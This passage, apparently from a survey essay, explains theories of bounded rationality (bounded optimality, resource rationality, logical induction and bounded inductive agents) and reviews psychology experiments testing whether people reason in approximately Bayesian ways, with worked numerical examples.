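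Their definition has three parts. An *environment* sends the agent observations and changes in response to its actions. A *machine* runs a program a limited number of instructions at a time, and may do nothing while the program is still working. A *utility function* scores the whole history that results. Let V(l, M, E) be the score of program l on machine M in environment E, and let p(E) be the probability of each environment. The *bounded-optimal* program is

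$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E} p(E)\, V(l, M, E)$$

where 𝓛_M contains every program that the machine can run. An ideal agent maximises the same sum, but over every possible way of responding to observations, whether or not a program could produce the responses in time. A program that searches a chess game to its end would choose perfect moves, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock.

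Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory playing chess against human grandmasters under tournament rules. It can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results. Nobody knows which one, but the computer could run it, so it is always possible to meet the standard of running the best program for the machine. The theory still uses expected utility and a prior over environments, but these belong to the designer, and the program itself needn't have any credences.

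Their main example is a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has two reading procedures. The fast one takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and the slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter scores 1, and the machine uses the best answer it has when time runs out.

| Time pressure | Fast only | Slow only | Fast, then slow |
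|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter always comes after 6 seconds | 0.60 | **0.90** | 0.60 |
| No deadline, but each second costs 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.65** | 0.55 |
| No deadline, but each second costs 0.15 | **0.30** | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Next letter equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds | 0.48 | 0.45 | **0.57** |

Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is always enough when the deadline is known or when each second of delay lowers the answer's value by the same amount. When the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to get a rough answer first and then try to improve it. They simulated a letter sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks. When letters came every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% more per second than the best single network on the same hardware. In another test, the advantage of using a sequence grew as the arrival times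 became less regular.

Limits can also change what counts as a good strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, although they would both be better off cooperating. Ideal players who play a fixed number of rounds defect in every one. Abraham Neyman published a theorem in 1985 showing that players whose memory is small enough compared with the number of rounds have an equilibrium in which they cooperate in almost every round. Someone who treated these players as ideal ones that make small errors would wrongly predict that they mostly defect.

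Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there is some constant k such that, at every sufficiently high level of environment complexity, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. A program's performance at each level is its worst result among environments of that complexity. The definition ignores constant factors in machine speed, much as big-O analysis ignores constant factors in running time.

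This lets designers build a program without knowing what kind of time pressure it will face. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then two seconds, then four, then eight. The earlier attempts together take no longer than the current one, and the current one allows at most twice the time needed, so a machine four times faster makes up for both. On such a machine, the mail sorter would have a fast answer after 0.5 seconds and a slow one after 2.25, and in the last row of the table it would score 0.80 instead of 0.57. If delay lowers the score, though, the program also needs a target at which to stop, which is Simon's aspiration level.

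### How many trees to remember

*Resource rationality* applies a similar idea to minds. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set it out as a general method in 2020. Let H be the set of ways of thinking that a particular mind could carry out. The resource-rational one is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \left( \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the decision}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of the thinking}] \right)$$

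With two reading procedures and a price per second, this is the same calculation as in the mail-sorting table.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, gives the example of someone who has to say whether a distant tree is a pine or a birch. Suppose a correct answer wins £1, and 70% of trees that look like this are pines. The person's memory contains such trees in the same proportion, but they can't read off the percentage. They can only recall such trees at random, one at a time, and then go with the majority. Each recall takes effort worth 2p to them.

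| Trees recalled | Chance of being right | Net gain with a £1 prize | Net gain with a £5 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50.0% | 50.0p | £2.50 |
| 1 | 58.0% | **56.0p** | £2.88 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 55.4p | £3.01 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 53.5p | £3.07 |
| 11 | 66.9% | 44.9p | **£3.12** |
| 21 | 68.9% | 26.9p | £3.03 |

*Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, from a series of blog posts on Thorstad's own theory, argues that any good account of bounded rationality must handle trade-offs between the effort of thinking and its benefits, and must recommend more thought when more is at stake. For example, you should recall a single tree when £1 is at stake, and eleven when £5 is at stake.

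If you recall one tree each time, you will say "pine" for 70% of these trees and "birch" for the rest. Psychologists have found this *matching bias* in many kinds of judgement. You would be right more often if you always said "pine", but Thorstad thinks the bias can result from fully rational inquiry when time is short or thinking takes a lot of effort. We need experiments to find out whether people really think this way.

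However, I used 70% to calculate the table. If you knew that figure, you would say "pine" without recalling anything and win 70p on average. You need a policy for trees whose percentages you don't know. If every percentage of pines from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the best policy is to recall one tree for a £1 prize and five for a £5 prize. That policy is sensible for a bounded agent, but I needed a prior over percentages and some integration to work it out. This theory still uses the ideal Bayesian calculation, but the modeller does it rather than the agent.

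### Prices on unproved sentences

None of these theories explains what credence to give a mathematical claim that nobody has had time to prove. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in mathematical sentences, where a ticket pays £1 if its sentence is true. Each day a computer publishes prices, which serve as its credences, while a separate process slowly proves sentences and lists them.

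The *traders* are computer programs that look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell. Any program can take part if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader *exploits* the market if, given what has been proved so far, its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The *no-exploitation criterion* is that no such trader exploits the market, and a computer whose prices meet it is a *logical inductor*. The trader has to be fast and able to go on making money forever, whereas a Dutch book needs only one guaranteed loss, which the bookmaker can take as long as necessary to find.

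Suppose that each day the market prices a new sentence of the form "this very distant digit of pi is a 7", and that no fast program can predict the digits. If the price of a £1 ticket stayed at 20p, a trader could keep selling tickets, pay out on about a tenth of them and make an average of 10p on each. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such tickets at about 10p, which matches the credence a sensible person would have.

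The paper proves many similar guarantees. The price of each sentence settles towards a final value, and these final prices obey the rules of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market learns to price them near £1 as they come up, even if their proofs are too long to have been found yet. The final price of a sentence that can be neither proved nor disproved is always between £0 and £1, never at either end. The prices also become well calibrated, and the market learns what its own prices are.

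The criterion doesn't require a grain of truth. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every possible observation, whereas a trader can bet on the few sentences it can evaluate and ignore the rest. But the traders' wealth plays much the same role as the weights in a Bayesian mixture, since traders that bet well gain influence over prices.

The guarantees apply only in the long run. If you replaced the first billion days of prices with random numbers, the market would still meet the criterion, because nobody can make an unlimited profit in a billion days. On any particular day the prices may be incoherent. Garrabrant and his co-authors describe an algorithm that meets the criterion. Unlike Solomonoff induction, it is computable, but it is far too slow to use, and they have no useful bounds on how quickly its prices become good. Ngo doubted that logical induction escapes his criticism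 of the Bayesian ideal, and on this point his doubt is reasonable.

### A bet on a distant digit of pi

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) builds a theory of choice on a similar idea. Suppose you can have either 60p or a ticket that pays £1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is a 1. Bayesian decision theory implies that you should work out the digit and choose accordingly. Since nobody can do that, most people would say that you should take the 60p, and the theory is meant to explain why.

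Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. Its hypotheses are programs that do the same, by recommending an option and promising a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not be higher than its rewards, on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises.

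Suppose each choice is between a ticket on a different distant digit of pi and a sure amount that varies. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that. This promise is always kept, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure amount. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 49p. If the agent can't predict the digits, the ticket pays 50p on average in the tests, so the estimates must eventually be at least 49p too. The same goes for promises of 49.9p and 49.99p. The agent must therefore expect, and actually earn, the larger of 50p and the sure amount. It can do that only by taking the ticket when the sure amount is below 50p and refusing it when the sure amount is above 50p. In the long run, when the sure amount is 60p, the agent will almost always take it, without ever having had a credence about the digit.

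Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent using an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record will be tested again.

The theory also covers choices that refer to the agent. Suppose one option pays 50p, and the other pays £1 if the agent's program chooses the 50p and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it would take and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 50p.

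Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind needs more computing than the hypotheses it tests, although the extra factor can grow as slowly as you like. So if its hypotheses are all the programs that run within a certain time, the agent isn't one of them. The agent may also get any particular bet wrong, even all of the first million. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell us the best way to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, and they settle for an agent that learns. It is an open question whether the conditions could be strengthened to make the agent's estimates coherent.

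### The regress

If thinking takes time and computation, so does deciding how to think. An agent that wants to deliberate in the best way has to work out what that way is, then how long to spend working it out, and so on. Russell and Subramanian say that choosing what to compute is often harder than the original problem. This *regress objection* is serious because a theory meant for bounded agents seems to need an unbounded agent to apply it.

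Russell and Subramanian reply by giving the calculation to the designer, who does it once for a program that will make many decisions. About a trillion sequences can be built from 40 networks, but their method finds the best one in on the order of a million steps. In my smaller example, the best program correctly sorts 9 more letters in every 100 than the fast procedure alone, so the designer's one calculation leads to 90,000 more correct deliveries after a million letters.

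But the designer is bounded too. John Binder showed in 1994 that even this scheduling problem has very hard cases if the designer can learn about the deadlines only by asking for one probability at a time. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer classes of programs. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the designer may face the same paradoxes of self-reference as the agent would have.

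Learning can replace some of the designer's calculation. Suppose a mail-sorting machine learns its reading procedures from examples. If each procedure's quality is within 0.02 of the best possible for its running time, and is estimated to within 0.01, then the resulting program scores at most 0.04 less than the best possible program. This follows from a theorem of Russell and Subramanian, which assumes that the letters keep coming from the same source but doesn't require anyone to know the best program.

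Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, replies to a similar worry about explaining which inferences an agent should make. In many areas of mathematics, no program can decide in every case what follows from what, but logicians have still learned a lot about what logical consequence is. Icard hopes to make the same kind of progress on which inferences are worth making, judging them by whether they help the agent reach its goals. For example, a waiter who brings three dishes to three people and learns who ordered two of them infers who ordered the third. Countless other conclusions also follow, but they wouldn't help him serve the third dish.

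This argument defends bounded rationality as a standard for judging thinkers, which is also how Yudkowsky defended the Bayesian ideal. I think the bounded standard has an advantage because you can run two mail-sorting programs on the same machine and see which one scores higher, even if you don't know what the best program is. Nobody can measure a program against Solomonoff induction this way.

### Which limits count as an excuse

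Philosophers disagree about whether the ideal is still needed once we have theories of this kind. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, argues that it is. When we say that someone ought to do something, we mean that it is the best thing possible given the circumstances we are treating as fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5.40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements can be true because only the second treats her distance from the library as fixed.

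Carr thinks that ideal and non-ideal theories of belief rank beliefs the same way and differ only in what they treat as fixed. If we hold someone's memory and computing power fixed, they ought to do the best they can within those limits. They ought to be logically omniscient if we hold none of their mental limits fixed. The ideal therefore applies to real people, though all of them fall short of it.

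Carr defends studying ideal rationality on the grounds that the choice of which mental limits to hold fixed is partly arbitrary. We excuse people for thinking slowly, but not for exaggerating how right they are in an argument with their spouse, although both are limits of the human mind. She doubts there is a principled way to decide which limits should excuse people. She also thinks non-ideal standards depend on social conventions about which ways of forming beliefs to approve of. In her view, only the ideal standard avoids both problems.

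Thorstad replies that cognitive scientists already draw a suitable line. A mind's *architecture* is what stays constant over time and across tasks, such as the capacity of its working memory. He would hold the architecture fixed and judge everything the mind does with it. Slow processing would then be an excuse, but overconfidence wouldn't, because a mind with the same architecture could have reached a more modest conclusion. He also sees no need to bring in conventions. If you can think faster than your neighbour, it may be rational for you to think longer about a question, whatever other people approve of.

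This answers most of Carr's examples, but it depends on a time scale. Carr says that in one sense she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, since a few years of stretching would be enough, and in another she can't, since today she would fall on her face. Some mental limits may also be fixed today but changeable with training. Thorstad holds fixed what nobody can change at the moment of choice, which is reasonable for judging a single choice but less so for judging how someone has trained their mind.

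*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies to Carr that anyone who wants robust norms has to do some non-ideal theory to check whether the main results about ideal agents also hold in other settings.

### When a bounded agent should look Bayesian

Thorstad thinks that bounded rationality and Bayesianism can be compatible. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)* uses the name "Standard Picture" for the view that rationality consists entirely of consistency or coherence. Bayesians who hold people to this standard must conclude that everyone is irrational. Thorstad suggests that they ask instead which way of thinking has the highest expected utility for someone with a given architecture in a given environment. The answer may be a shortcut such as recalling one tree, and it might describe how people really think. He thinks this approach is the best hope for Bayesians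 who want their theory to apply literally to people.

*Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?* (2023) objects that people can approximate Bayesian calculations and still fall far short of Bayesian standards of rationality. The tree example supports this. Someone who recalls a single tree may be making the best use of a slow memory, but they may give different answers if asked about the same tree twice. Thorstad can call their thinking rational even when their answers are incoherent.

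In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), Icard starts from a notion of rationality for bounded agents that doesn't assume Bayesianism, and asks when agents that are rational in this sense would be approximately Bayesian. He illustrates this with costs inspired by thermodynamics.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had developed costs of this kind in 2013. Suppose an agent starts with default probabilities p₀(h) and pays for moving away from them. The price is T for each unit of *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If u(h) is the reward for relying on hypothesis h, the best probabilities are

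$$p(h) \propto p_0(h)\, e^{u(h)/T}$$

If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that h gave to the data, the formula becomes Bayes' rule when T is 1. An agent that started with even odds on the two coins then assigns a probability of 0.80 to the biased one after three heads. If the penalty for changing its beliefs is twice as large (T = 2), it should stop at 0.67, and if the penalty is half as large (T = 0.5), it should go on to 0.94. With a penalty of this form, a rational bounded agent will always look roughly Bayesian, in that it multiplies a prior by something that depends on the evidence. But it follows Bayes' rule exactly only when T is 1, so we would need to know how large the agent's penalty for computation is before we could say how closely it should follow the rule.

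### Ranking theories that may all be false

Thinking of new hypotheses also takes time, so a bounded agent may never consider the true one. In *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents*, Fuchs and Hartmann (2024) compare such an agent with an ideal agent that considers every theory. They find that both agents rank the bounded agent's theories in the same order if the bounded agent knows enough about what its theories imply.

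The alternating coin shows why this is possible. Suppose an ideal agent starts with equal credence in your two hypotheses, "fair" and "80% heads", and in a third, "alternating". After twenty tosses, you both think that "fair" is about 87 times as likely as "80% heads", because the third hypothesis doesn't affect the ratio of the other two. But you are 99% sure that the coin is fair, while the ideal agent gives this a probability of about one in a million. Your ranking of your two hypotheses is correct, but it won't help you predict the next toss.

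The result is more useful to a scientist who wants to know which of the existing theories to work on. The philosopher John Earman worried that someone who invents a theory to fit data they already have would be so impressed by the fit that they would give the theory too high a prior, and then count the same data again as evidence for it. Fuchs and Hartmann recommend setting priors by a fixed rule that spreads credence as evenly as the available information allows. The order in which the theories and the data arrived should then make no difference.

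The condition that the agent know what its theories imply is demanding. Even Einstein had to work out that his own theory accounted for Mercury's orbit. Fuchs and Hartmann's agent doesn't have to think of every theory, but for those it does think of, it needs much of the logical omniscience that real scientists lack.

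## Experiments on people

Someone who recalls a single tree before answering may be making the best use of a slow memory, but we can find out only through experiments whether people think this way. Psychologists usually choose a task, work out what an ideal Bayesian would answer, and compare that with what people say. If the answers match, people may be using something like Bayes' rule, or a cruder method that happens to give the same answers. If the answers differ, people may be reasoning badly, or the psychologists may have been wrong about what people believe and want, or how much thinking they can do.

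### Films, poems and pharaohs

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which people seemed to ignore priors and rely on error-prone rules of thumb. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) used questions closer to ordinary life, such as how much a film will take in total if it has taken $10 million so far, or how long a poem is if a friend reads you line 5. They asked 350 undergraduates to make one prediction on each of five subjects. They varied the starting number from student to student and asked for intuitions instead of calculations.

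Griffiths and Tenenbaum needed priors and likelihoods to work out the ideal answers. They took most of the priors from websites that listed, among other things, the takings of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems and the reigns of 126 pharaohs. For the likelihood, they assumed that you are equally likely to hear about a film at any point on the way to its final total. If the total is T, every amount up to T has a probability density of 1/T.

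Film takings roughly follow a *power law*, in which the prior for a total of T is proportional to T⁻ᵞ. Most films earn little and a few earn a fortune. If a film has taken t so far, multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

$$P(\text{total} > x \mid t) = \left(\frac{t}{x}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The ideal guess is the total that the film is equally likely to end up above or below. Setting the formula equal to one half gives x = 2^(1/γ) × t. For real films γ is about 1.7, so the ideal guess is about 1.5 times the takings so far, or $60 million for a film that has taken $40 million.

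Lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of about 75 years, so the ideal guess of a man's total lifespan is about 75 if he is 18 or 39, and a few years more than his present age if he is 75. The rule above would predict that the 75-year-old will live to 112. To predict the total length of a pharaoh's reign, the ideal rule adds a fixed number of years to the reign so far.

The students' median guesses were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for lifespans, box-office takings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives. They were also close for cake baking times, which follow no simple curve. So the students as a group used different rules for different subjects without being told which to use.

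Students who were told how long a pharaoh had reigned so far guessed too high when predicting his total reign. With the true distribution of reigns as its prior, the ideal rule adds about 6.5 years to the reign so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other undergraduates how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. With a prior based on that answer, the ideal rule adds about 12.4 years, which is close to what the first group added. For time spent on hold with a telephone box office, nobody was sure of the true distribution, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum worked backwards from the students' guesses to the prior that fitted them best. That prior was a power law, for which the ideal rule predicts a total wait a third longer than the wait so far.

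These results differ in strength. The film takings came from a website, so the students' guesses could easily have failed to match them. The prior for the pharaohs came from a separate group of students, so a mismatch was possible there too. But Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the prior for waiting times because it fitted the guesses, so we learn almost nothing from the fit about whether people are good at predicting how long they will wait.

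### A crowd with short memories

In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei pointed out that each student had made only one guess about each subject, so the group's guesses could match the ideal even if individuals knew very little. They proposed a model, *MinK*, in which each person remembers only a few cases, usually two. To predict the lifespan of a man of 50, a person discards any remembered cases who died younger and answers with the smallest remaining age. If none remain, the person adds a fixed percentage to 50. With two memories per person, this model reproduced the group's medians more closely than the Bayesian model did.

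Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, designed an experiment to tell the two models apart. They asked each person about the same subject twenty times, and used each answer to set the next question. For example, if someone predicted that a man would live to 89, the next question was about a man whose age was a random number up to 89.

Suppose you remember two people, who died at 70 and 89. When asked to predict the age at which an 83-year-old man will die, you say 89. The next man is 74, and you say 89 again. The one after that is 31, so you say 70. From then on every man is 70 or younger, so you always say 70. In simulations of people with two memories, at least 94% had settled on a single answer after ten rounds for five of the six topics, and 77% had for film takings.

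Lewandowsky and his co-authors assumed that people answer by drawing at random from their posterior. The experiment needed this further assumption because a Bayesian who always gave the posterior median would also answer predictably. Griffiths and Kalish had proved in 2007 that the answers of someone who draws at random eventually follow the prior exactly, whatever the first question was. If your last answer was a typical lifespan, a random age within it is a typical age at which to meet someone, and a random draw from your posterior for that age is again a typical lifespan.

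Thirty-five people in Australia and Louisiana took part. The table compares how well each model predicted the spread of their last ten answers. The slope is how much a person's answer rose, on average, when the number in the question rose by one.

| Subject | Error of the Bayesian model | Error of the two-memory model | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings ($ million) | 34.6 | 125.2 | 0.86 |
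| Poem lengths (lines) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.65 |
| Lifespans (years) | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.22 |
| Pharaohs' reigns (years) | 3.3 | 16.9 | 0.82 |
| Film running times (minutes) | 10.7 | 18.6 | 0.13 |
| Cake baking times (minutes) | 7.0 | 10.9 | 0.22 |

The two-memory model did slightly better on the spread of answers for poems and lifespans. But it predicts slopes of almost exactly zero, and the average slope was reliably higher than that for every topic. For running times, 16 of the 35 people had slopes of zero or less, but this hardly helps to decide between the models because the ideal Bayesian's slopes would also be close to zero there.

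This rules out the possibility that people consult the same two memories every time, but they could still have a large stock of memories and retrieve a few new ones for each question. As Lewandowsky and colleagues explain, if such people favour the right memories, their answers will look like random draws from the posterior. The experiment also can't separate the prior from the rule for choosing an answer, because people's answers are the only evidence for either. It can establish only that people behaved as if they had roughly the right priors and drew their answers at random from their posteriors.

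### Why one sample may be enough

Mozer and his co-authors thought the number of memories mattered. If people had needed about twenty each, they wouldn't have considered this a different account from the Bayesian one, but two seemed too few to count as an approximation. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) reply in *One and Done?* that two can be enough. They use *sample* to mean one possibility that comes to mind at random, with a chance equal to its posterior probability.

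They describe a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, in which more than a hundred people learned to sort items into two groups and then sorted seven new ones. A Bayesian model that averaged over every possible sorting rule predicted almost perfectly the share of people who would put each item in the first group. But each person's seven answers looked as if that person had used only one or two rules, with more people using the more probable rules.

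Icard goes further and suggests that a credence may consist of sampling. On this view, a credence of 0.7 that a tree is a pine is a tendency for "pine" to come to mind 70% of the time when you consider the question. You could then have credences without storing any numbers.

The ideal Bayesian would instead say "pine" every time, and so be right more often than someone who takes one sample. By that standard, the people in these experiments were making a mistake. Isaac Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, cites a 2011 argument by Frederick Eberhardt and David Danks that answers spread out like the posterior are therefore not evidence that people are approximately rational.

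Vul and his co-authors defend the mistake by taking into account the time each choice takes. Suppose you make a long series of choices between two options, winning £1 for each right choice and losing £1 for each wrong one. The probability that the better option is right varies from choice to choice and is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. Acting on a choice takes five seconds, and each sample takes extra time. You choose the option that most of your samples favour.

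| Samples per choice | Right choices | Winnings per hour if a sample takes 1 second | Winnings per hour if a sample takes 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50.0% | £0 | £0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | **£200** | £235 |
| 3 | 70.0% | £180 | £272 |
| 7 | 72.2% | £133 | **£281** |
| 21 | 73.9% | £66 | £242 |

Someone who knew the whole posterior would be right 75% of the time, so the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best with these payoffs unless acting takes roughly ten times as long as sampling. They get similar results for choices among up to 32 options. The best number of samples rises with the logarithm of the number of options, and psychologists have known since the 1950s that the time people take to choose follows a similar pattern.

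When the answer is a point on a scale, whether it is worth taking care depends on how hard the task is. They compare this to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Aiming carefully is pointless if the bin is on the pavement below the Empire State Building or an inch below your hand, but worthwhile if it is across the room.

If people choose how much to think in this way, they should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and his co-authors tested this against 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would come next. They estimated the number of samples from how strongly people favoured the more common outcome. The estimates were higher in studies where better guessing earned more money (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This is encouraging, but the studies came from different laboratories and differed in other ways, so something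 besides money may explain part of the correlation.

The table also treats drawing a sample from the correct posterior as a single quick step. Vul and his co-authors mean an exact sample that doesn't depend on the previous one, but many computer methods produce a series of samples that resemble one another. Even approximate inference can be NP-hard, so producing one good sample may take most of the computation. Isaac Davis adds that imitating the ideal isn't always the best use of limited resources, because a shortcut that doesn't resemble Bayes' rule can sometimes give better results for the same effort.

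### Waiting for a bus

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate. People gave lower estimates after a low number, even though they had just watched the wheel produce it by chance. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have in mind, the *anchor*, and don't move far enough away from it.

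Stopping early might be sensible if each adjustment takes time. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) predicted from this idea that people should adjust less when taking time is heavily penalized and more when errors are. To test this, they recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. The participants saw when a bus had left on ten earlier days, then predicted when a passenger who had reached the stop at a certain time would get on. They could earn 100 points, worth one cent, for each prediction. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both, or neither.

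The researchers estimated each person's starting point from their answers, and then how far the predictions moved from there towards the actual departure time.

| | No charge for errors | Charge for errors |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for time | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Charge for time | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Both charges had the predicted effect. They did so again in a second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the anchor.

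The incomplete adjustment is weak evidence of anchoring by itself. The delays were partly random, so even the best possible forecaster would have predicted too late a time when the bus happened to be early and too early a time when it was late. The differences between the four conditions are better evidence, because the buses were equally unpredictable in all of them. But almost any theory predicts that people will take more care when errors lose them points and hurry when taking longer does. Lieder and colleagues therefore need the sizes of the effects, as well as their directions, to support their own theory in particular. They report that their model fitted the data better than several alternatives, including an older account of anchoring by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich.

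Researchers have explained other biases in the same way. *Availability bias* is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and extreme events come to mind easily. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that thinking of extreme events too often may be a good use of limited time. If you considered only three possibilities, drawn in proportion to their probability, you would overlook a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster 97% of the time. Someone who thinks of disasters more often than they occur is less likely to overlook it.

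### How to make any answer optimal

Suppose people hear that a film has taken $40 million and predict a total of $80 million, when the ideal guess is $60 million. A psychologist could still call them optimal by changing the prior, and say that they think blockbusters are more common than they are. If the prior had a γ of 1 instead of 1.7, $80 million would be the ideal guess. The psychologist could instead change the likelihood, and say that people assume they hear about most films early in their run. Another option is to change the assumption about what people want. If they would rather guess too high than too low, they might report a figure that they think the film has only a 31% chance of beating, which is again $80 million. And if one person says $50 million and another $200 million, the psychologist could suggest that each of them stopped after one sample because thinking takes effort.

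Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012), and Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013) all criticised Bayesian psychology. The dispute centres on how freely psychologists can choose a model's priors, likelihoods and loss functions. If they can choose these after seeing people's answers, it is hard to imagine any answers that would count against the model.

Griffiths and three colleagues replied that the critics had misunderstood what Bayesian psychologists believe. According to *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (Bowers and Davis, 2012), they argued that researchers rarely claim people are close to optimal, and that few if any think the brain performs or approximates Bayesian calculations. They said researchers use Bayesian models as tools for explaining why people might behave as they do. They treated the study of everyday predictions as one of the rare cases where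 researchers do claim people are close to optimal, and agreed that a claim of optimality needs strong constraints.

This is a reasonable reply to the charge of exaggeration. But if a Bayesian model is only a tool for producing hypotheses, a close fit between the model and people's answers is no longer evidence that people reason well. The reply also doesn't explain how researchers would discover that a hypothesis is bad. The predictions about films meet the demand for constraints because the prior came from a website, but the predictions about waiting on hold don't.

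Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, describes how the field has divided since then. Many Bayesian psychologists have stopped claiming that people are optimal. They estimate priors and other quantities from people's answers and use Bayes' rule to describe what people do. Many who still want to talk about optimality have adopted the approach in *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), which accounts for the time and computation that thinking takes. But this gives researchers another quantity to adjust, so the critics' objection applies with more force unless somebody measures that quantity separately.

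### Learning from mismatches

People usually justify comparing behaviour with an optimum as a way to explain why minds work as they do, to defend the claim that minds are well designed, or to find a starting point for a theory. Fleig-Goldstein thinks a better reason is that mismatches between behaviour and the optimum are evidence about how the mind works.

The psychologist John Anderson introduced *rational analysis* in 1990. The method starts by assuming that people's behaviour is optimal for their goals and surroundings. If their behaviour doesn't match the prediction, the researcher revises the description of the goals or surroundings and tries again. If no revision works, the method has no further step. Once the theory includes the mind's limits, a mismatch becomes a clue to a limit the researcher didn't know about. The researcher adds that limit, works out what would now be optimal,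 and looks for the next mismatch.

Fleig-Goldstein compares this with the study of gravity after Newton. Planets move in complicated ways, but astronomers could calculate how they would move if only the known bodies were pulling on them, and then look for the cause of any difference from the observed motion. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where he had predicted. But the method can also mislead, as it did when Le Verrier later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found Vulcan, because the anomaly came from an error in Newton's theory, as Einstein showed.

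A psychologist who explains a mismatch between people and the ideal model by a hidden limit needs independent evidence of that limit. Astronomers proposed two unseen planets, Neptune and Vulcan, to explain irregularities in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, but telescopes found only Neptune. If, for example, the explanation is that people can hold only two possibilities in mind, a separate memory test should show the same limit, and people who do better on that test should come closer to the ideal.

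Psychologists can test whether people hold a particular prior by asking them a second question. Suppose people predict that a film will gross $80 million, and a psychologist thinks this is because they overestimate how common blockbusters are. The psychologist can ask them how likely the film is to pass $60 million. They should say about 67% if they have that prior, but 50% if they have the right prior and guessed high because they hate guessing too low. If they say 50%, the psychologist's explanation fails, however well it fitted the original guesses.

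The experiment with the buses already contains a failed prediction of this kind. When people lost points for time but not for errors, they could have scored highest by clicking anywhere at once, without looking at the timetable. They still moved 19.6% of the way towards the right answer, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points, so they can't have been maximising points alone. They may plausibly like being right even when it brings no points, but that explanation adds a new quantity to the theory. Researchers could estimate its size from this condition and then, before running another experiment, predict how far people will adjust when the penalty for time is doubled.

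Some results would be difficult to explain by any limit on computation. An example would be people regularly becoming more confident of a claim after seeing evidence that they themselves accept as counting against it. A person who stops thinking early may change their mind too little, and a person who relies on a single sample may change it erratically, but neither should regularly change it in the wrong direction.

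A theory can also fail because a rival does better. The two-memory model lost clearly because it made a definite prediction, that people would settle on one answer and repeat it. It had done better than Griffiths and Tenenbaum's Bayesian model on the group's medians a year earlier, and only a new experiment reversed that result. Isaac Davis's point about shortcuts means that a resource-rational model also has to be compared with methods that don't imitate Bayes' rule, given the same time and memory. People might use their limited resources very well without approximating the ideal Bayesian at all.

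## Experiments on trained neural networks

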